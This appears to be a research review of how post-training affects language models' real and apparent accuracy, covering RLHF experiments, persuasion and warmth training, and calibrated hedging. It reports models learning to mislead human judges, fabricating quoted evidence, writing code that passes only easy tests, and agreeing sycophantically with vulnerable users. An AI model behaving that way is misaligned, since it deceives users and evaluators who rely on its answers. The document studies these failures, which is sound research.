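| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was overestimation. The first two rows can be used to estimate how much of it came from people accepting more wrong answers. Each newly accepted wrong answer adds to both approval and mistakes, while each newly accepted right answer adds to approval and removes a mistake. If accuracy was constant, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted must have risen by half the sum of the two changes. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, the entire rise in approval. For reading with the general reward, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the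 specific reward, it is 10.8 points, more than the total rise, because people also accepted fewer right answers.

The scoring makes some judgements look more decisive than they were. Judges rated their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance. A judge who moved from "not sure" to 75% on a wrong answer therefore counts as newly misled. Much of the programming result may consist of such shifts, since the increase there was mainly in 75% ratings. On the reading questions, though, judges more often gave wrong answers a 100% rating.

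Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model's alignment training, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### Better arguments for the same wrong answers

One reading question asked what would happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals. The model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds, both before and after reinforcement learning. Before, it gave a loose argument about subscriptions and fees. Afterwards, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and sums in the billions. Wen and colleagues say it made up this evidence, and the sums concern whole economies rather than publishers' income.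 The judge agreed with the answer and cited the statistics.

The trained model's answers also contained fewer contradictions. In one case, the earlier version's answer supported one option and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake, while the trained version's answer supported the wrong option throughout.

After training, the model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on three to five tests of their own. Wrong programs often passed all of these, because training on two easy tests had taught the model to write programs that pass easy tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test the student tried.

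Hedging probably played little part in this. Wen and colleagues didn't count hedges, but in their published examples, answers from before and after training both open with wording such as "I think Answer B is right". Training changed the argument that followed. Programs don't contain such hedges. So training can make wrong answers more convincing without making them sound more certain, and counting hedges and boosters wouldn't detect this.

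In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, so people overestimated accuracy by less. On the reading questions, training rewarded only the choice of answer and not the argument for it, and the arguments often left judges unsure. On the programming questions, judges became more confident and better calibrated. Because the training method was otherwise the same, these results suggest that the flawed rewards caused the misleading answers.

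### Objections to the experiment

The judges had only three minutes, so they couldn't have properly read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Even before reinforcement learning, they were wrong about more than 40% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result may not apply to careful readers with plenty of time. It is more relevant to people who don't check a chatbot's answers.

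*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code, reran part of the training and found a more serious problem. Each passage was cut to fewer than 500 tokens during training, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage at all.

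In most cases, then, neither the model nor the reward model could determine the right answer, so training could improve little besides how persuasive the arguments were. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then corrected the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. In that version, though, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the original pattern was fragile even without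 the full passages.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model, to imitate raters who have no time to read a long article. They added that common training software also cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since real raters often judge answers they can't check. It is weaker for the model being trained, because shortening that model's passages doesn't imitate a careless rater, and a developer who noticed the problem would want to fix it. The paper also presented its training as a standard process. Its list of training inputs mentions questions and answer options but no passages, and it doesn't discuss the omission.

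The critique doesn't refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgements, so they don't know how often people would have accepted the corrected model's wrong answers. At 72% accuracy, people could have fewer false beliefs overall and still accept a larger share of the wrong answers, as in the invented case above. Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the programming experiment. That experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But most problems were complete, and the two-test reward is a plausible imitation of a hurried reviewer. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although it is based on ten students.

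All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024. A more capable model could get more reward by being right, which would reduce the pressure to mislead, but it could also write better arguments for its wrong answers. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

### Training for persuasion

Two large studies have measured how training a model for a particular style affects its accuracy. Neither study tested training for general helpfulness, which is the aim of ordinary RLHF, or measured how accurate people thought the answers were.

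In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025; published in *Science* later that year) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them of one side. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. They also had an AI with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

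They tried two kinds of training for persuasion. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. For the other, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This doesn't alter the assistant itself, but it selects for the same thing as RLHF with that reward model would. The table adds a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that probably differ only in OpenAI's post-training:

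| | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The first two rows are for Llama 3.1 models, which moved people by 7.3 points without this training. The reward model therefore made them about a third more persuasive and reduced their accuracy by a fairly small amount. Fine-tuning made them more accurate and no more persuasive, so training on persuasive material doesn't always lower accuracy.

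The GPT-4o comparison is the most striking. It is also more relevant to ordinary alignment training than the other rows, because OpenAI trained both versions for general use. But it is the hardest to interpret, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed and the researchers measured accuracy only while the models were trying to persuade someone.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the models' persuasiveness to the number of factual claims they make. When told to argue with facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Participants therefore got about twice as many true claims, while the number of false claims per conversation rose from about two to at least nine.

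Extra claims don't fully explain the reward model's effect on persuasion. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which would predict a gain of about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32 points, so the reward model must also have selected for something else.

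The false claims seem to be a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds. When told to make information up, the largest Llama model made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Persuasion also didn't rise with the number of false claims after controlling for the total number of claims. The false claims can still do harm, since people may go on believing them.

People can change their opinion without being convinced that the claims they heard are accurate. For example, a person might support a policy more after hearing ten arguments, even while doubting half of them. The study shows that selecting for persuasion can lower accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate people thought the claims were.

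### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate, though warmth has little to do with persuasion or certainty. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their factual content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer.

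The warm models made more factual errors on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

Mistakes became more common when the user seemed vulnerable or already had the wrong answer. The difference in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a sentence expressing sadness was added to the question, and was 11 points when the user suggested a false answer. In the paper's illustration, someone who feels low says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

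Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates that ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. All but the smallest of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

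The study measured how warmth training affects accuracy, but nobody rated how accurate the warm answers seemed, so it can't show whether the training widens the gap. It is plausible that warmth makes answers seem more accurate, because people in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the competence of a flattering model more. But flattery and warmth aren't the same, and some readers may take a cool, concise answer as a sign of expertise. The warmth study also used only supervised fine-tuning, and its researchers say that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect on accuracy.

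### When post-training makes answers more accurate

Ordinary post-training has also made models much more truthful. In the InstructGPT paper's evaluation, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21% on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from a text the user supplies. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Requiring answers to be informative matters because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful, and InstructGPT did lean towards cautious answers.

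These gains came from the same kind of training that produced more convincing mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason for the different results is that raters who have the original text can see whether a summary adds something to it, while raters comparing two answers about an unfamiliar subject have nothing to check them against. The InstructGPT results don't show whether the gap between real and apparent accuracy narrowed, since people also liked its answers much more than GPT-3's.

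Rewards for checkable answers can raise accuracy further. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards for correct answers and a required format, without supervised fine-tuning or human ratings. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A gain of 55 points is quite likely to reduce any overestimate of the model's accuracy, because perceived accuracy would have to rise just as much to keep pace and cannot exceed 100%. The remaining mistakes may still be hard to notice, because a program that checks the final answer does not assess how convincing the working looks.

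### What the reward can detect

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the rewards differed in how well they detected right answers. The formula for the best possible RLHF solution shows how much this matters. Suppose a model is right half the time and writes convincingly in 20% of its answers, whether or not they are right. The reward gives one point for a convincing style, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Readers accept 80% of convincing answers and 50% of the others, and can't tell which are right. The only difference between the columns is how many points the reward gives for being right:

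| | Before training | 0.5 points for being right | 0.1 points | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| Convincing | 20% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Judged right | 56% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Overestimate | +6 points | −4 points | +14 points | +19 points |

Readers see the same improvement in all three trained models. In one, the answers have improved more than they appear to. In another, only the style has improved. The third model is more accurate than before, but people overestimate its accuracy by more than twice as much as they did before training. This case is easy to overlook because anyone who looked only at accuracy would call the training a success.

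The calculation assumes that the model can find the right answer once the reward favours it. Wen and colleagues' reading model usually couldn't, because it was missing most of the passage, so even a perfect rater would have had few correct answers to reward. A developer can therefore improve accuracy by giving the model better information, as well as by giving raters more time or better tools.

Who rates the answers also matters. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid raters from a product's own users, and consider it established that training on users' reactions has led deployed models to mislead people. Paid raters can have instructions, reference texts and time to check answers, while users who press a thumbs-up button often asked because they didn't know the answer.

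## Can training make hedges track accuracy, and do users then judge better?

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make it more accurate without showing users which answers are doubtful, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Some researchers now also reward models for stating confidence that matches their accuracy. These methods address doubt about facts, not balance on contested questions. They make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, but users benefit only if the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers and users interpret them as intended.

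### Rewards for calibrated confidence

At MIT, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer along with a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for its confidence. The reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for correctness. The second, called the Brier score, is a penalty for the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. With $q$ at 1, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

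Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right. If the model states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it states 1, the average is only 0.20. In general, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The best choice of $q$ is therefore $p$, which gives an average score of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

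The correctness term keeps a model from scoring better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it was sure was wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while the 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average. Some other penalties reward deliberate mistakes even with the correctness term. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative, the 60% answer would average about −0.07 with perfectly calibrated confidence, which is still worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

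The reward also encourages discrimination, meaning higher stated confidence in answers that are more likely to be right. If half of a model's answers are 90% likely to be right and half are 50% likely, stating 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would earn 0.04 points less per answer, on average, than stating 90% and 50%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked what it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on:

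| | Base model | Reward for correctness only | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: discrimination | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| New datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| New datasets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| New datasets: discrimination | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained only for correctness had 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it gave 100% confidence for every answer.

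MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an account of the research for a general audience, quotes one of the researchers as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. This was true on the new datasets, but on HotpotQA itself calibration error fell because accuracy rose, though stated confidence stayed too high. The account also says the researchers' method cuts calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On the new datasets, the method cut the error by a little over half, to 0.21, which is still large.

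In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%). A second model trained only to predict whether the answers were right had the same calibration error as the model trained with the reward, but discriminated better between right and wrong answers (0.78 against 0.67). Training the answering model to give its own confidence takes less compute than running two models, but that confidence is not always more informative.

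Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even the model trained with the calibration reward sometimes gave rival answers to unfamiliar questions confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

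### From a number to a phrase

A confidence score must be put into words to serve as a hedge. The simplest method uses fixed cut-offs, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. Newer methods choose from many more phrases.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. Suppose a model answers "It's Nouadhibou" and 11 of 20 sampled answers agree, for a confidence of 0.55. The method corrects that number with a curve fitted to earlier answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong. If answers with 55% agreement were right only 40% of the time, the confidence becomes 0.40. The method then searches a list for hedges that readers take to mean about 40%, and a second model adds one to the answer, as in "It's possibly Nouadhibou".

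This cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. When the researchers fitted the curve on one set and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. The method also worked better than telling the model to hedge when uncertain. However, three small language models stood in for readers, supplying the probabilities and judging the results. The researchers checked these models against human ratings, but no people used the rewritten answers to make decisions.

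In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer. The main reward is for scores that match the model's internal confidence, which they estimate from how consistently the model repeats the claim. Smaller rewards cover accuracy, calibration and format.

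The metacognitive part is a second prediction. The model estimates what share of its scores match its internal confidence, and the researchers compare this estimate, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with the measured share, $F_{\text{gold}}$:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If an answer's scores match better than average, training multiplies the credit for that match by $1 + Z$, where $Z$ is higher when the model predicted the share of matching scores more accurately. If 80% of the scores match, a model that predicted 90% gets a multiplier of 1.99, and one that predicted 20% gets 1.64. Training therefore favours answers where the model also judged its own scores well. Another model then replaces the scores with hedges suited to the audience.

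On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the second prediction, they scored 0.77 and 0.51. Turning the scores into hedges barely lowered the match, and accuracy didn't fall. With special prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

These scores measure the match with internal confidence, not accuracy, and the two goals can conflict. The gap between Llama's internal confidence and its accuracy, measured by the Brier score, fell from 0.33 to 0.20 without the second prediction but only to 0.26 with it.

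### Training against a simulated listener

A more direct approach is to reward the effect of the wording on a listener. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Mistral-7B write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model, acting as the listener, decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers deleted the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by how the rest sounded.

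They then ranked the outcomes to make pairs for DPO:

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best | Second |
| Wrong answer | Worst | Best |

The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong. When they were right, they used a more authoritative tone and gave more detail, which also affects how sure an answer sounds. In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the models were trained, and did not accept significantly fewer right ones.

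This is the most direct evidence that training can help users judge answers, because people read what the trained model wrote. But hedging may not explain all of the benefit, because the trained model also said "I don't know" more often, which left users with fewer answers that could mislead them.

LACIE resembles the training that made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiments, since both reward a model for how a judge reacts. But LACIE also checks each answer against a key, so it rewards sounding convincing only when the answer is right. Trivia questions have such keys, but many of the questions people ask chatbots don't, and training with a flawed key would reward a model for sounding authoritative on some wrong answers.

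### What people read into "very likely"

A model can use a phrase consistently and still mislead people who read it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how people interpret such phrases with how GPT-4o uses them in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. For people, they combined psychology studies covering 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. For GPT-4o, they used a set of science questions to find the value for each phrase that best predicted whether answers containing it were right.

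| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The GPT-4o column shows how strongly a phrase such as "very likely" indicated a right answer, not what the model would say the phrase means if asked. The exact figures deserve some suspicion because values of exactly 0 and 1 at the two ends suggest that the researchers rescaled them. Several unrelated phrases also share the same value, which suggests that there were few examples of each.

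People take "very likely" as a stronger claim than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when they contained "I think" than when they contained "very likely". On a set of school mathematics problems, giving GPT-4o's phrases the confidence levels people assign them produced a discrimination score of 0.41, worse than guessing. Using confidence levels fitted to the model raised the score to about 0.6.

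A fitted table helps a program that monitors the model, but users don't have one, so the model has to change so that "very likely" accompanies answers that are right about 85% of the time. Some users would still misread the phrase, because people interpret words such as "possible" so differently. Terranova and colleagues add that the meaning of "I think" and "probably" depends heavily on context.

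Users can misread numerical confidence labels too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

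### Do users judge better?

People use hedges well when an AI hedges on all its mistakes and nothing else. They did so in the capitals game, in the rounds where Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar with an AI that placed puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. They showed 210 people recordings of the AI's moves and asked whether it had picked the right piece.

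With only the AI's original messages and no view of the board, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of right ones. (The descriptions account for part of the improvement.)

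A real system has no perfect signal of which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. That uncertainty was a poor guide to mistakes, with a discrimination score of about 0.55. The calibration reward reached 0.68 on new questions, between that score and a perfect one, but its developers didn't test whether this helps users.

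Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw an indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. When the indicator showed confidence, the researchers set it high or low independently of whether the answer was right.

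People who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also gave answers marked high confidence 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. The indicator therefore affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a drug at five times the correct dose.

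The researchers found no sign that an indicator's effect depended on whether the answer was right. If the effects of the indicator and of correctness simply add up, then with perfect indicators, right answers would be marked high and score about 3.85, while wrong answers would be marked low and score about 3.54. By this rough estimate, the gap would double to 0.31 points, but people would still rate wrong answers as more accurate than not.

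The indicators may have had little effect because each participant saw only one and so couldn't compare a low-confidence answer with a high-confidence one. Participants also had nothing at stake.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. They could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word:

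| | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Participants' accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting doubtful words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about six points, so it didn't help people tell them apart. One possible reason for the increase is that highlighting a few words made the rest of the answer look reliable.

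The display for each step didn't change agreement significantly, but it reduced checking. People clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the diagram of the reasoning let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be useful if the scores were reliable, but the model wasn't trained to produce calibrated scores, and the researchers deliberately didn't select for good ones.

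Helping users decide what to do about a doubtful claim may matter as much as flagging it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the claims most worth checking in a long answer, explains the concern and suggests a response. It helped people check more efficiently and with less effort than ordinary confidence cues did, though only 18 people tried it.

### What hedging costs

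Hedges lose their value if a model uses them too freely. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong:

| | Selective model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong answers among them | 8 | 9 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 40% | 15% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A user who checks every hedged answer catches one more mistake with the cautious model, but has to check 40 more answers to do it. Most people would probably stop checking. The calibration reward discourages excessive hedging by penalising doubt about right answers, but a developer still has to decide how low confidence should be before the model hedges.

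Users might also prefer a model that hedges less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system again, though those hedges were random. Warren and colleagues found that people had a better first impression of the chatbot and trusted it more when the indicator showed high confidence.

But people also say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% said knowing this was important for health questions, and 59% said so for everyday questions such as recipes. However, few asked chatbots for a confidence rating.

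How a model hedges also affects how much people like it. In Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' study, evaluators preferred varied hedges to the repetitive ones of an earlier method in more than nine out of ten comparisons, including those of helpfulness. The study didn't compare the varied hedges with plain answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, participants rated the system about the same with and without uncertainty displays, so showing doubt doesn't always make people like a system less.

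The benefit of a hedge may appear only once people learn whether the answer was right. After Warren and colleagues revealed this for each answer, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Average trust had fallen by 0.57 points among people who saw high confidence and by 0.41 among those who saw low confidence. Confident mistakes reduced trust the most, and one participant said in an interview that they "would probably not use AI again" after such a mistake.

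Users who rate an answer as soon as they read it usually don't know yet whether it is right. Their ratings therefore reflect how annoying a hedge is but not how useful the warning turns out to be, so training on them could remove hedges that users would later have appreciated. To measure both, a study would have to give people a well-calibrated model or an ordinary one for several weeks, let them discover its mistakes, and then ask which they would keep.
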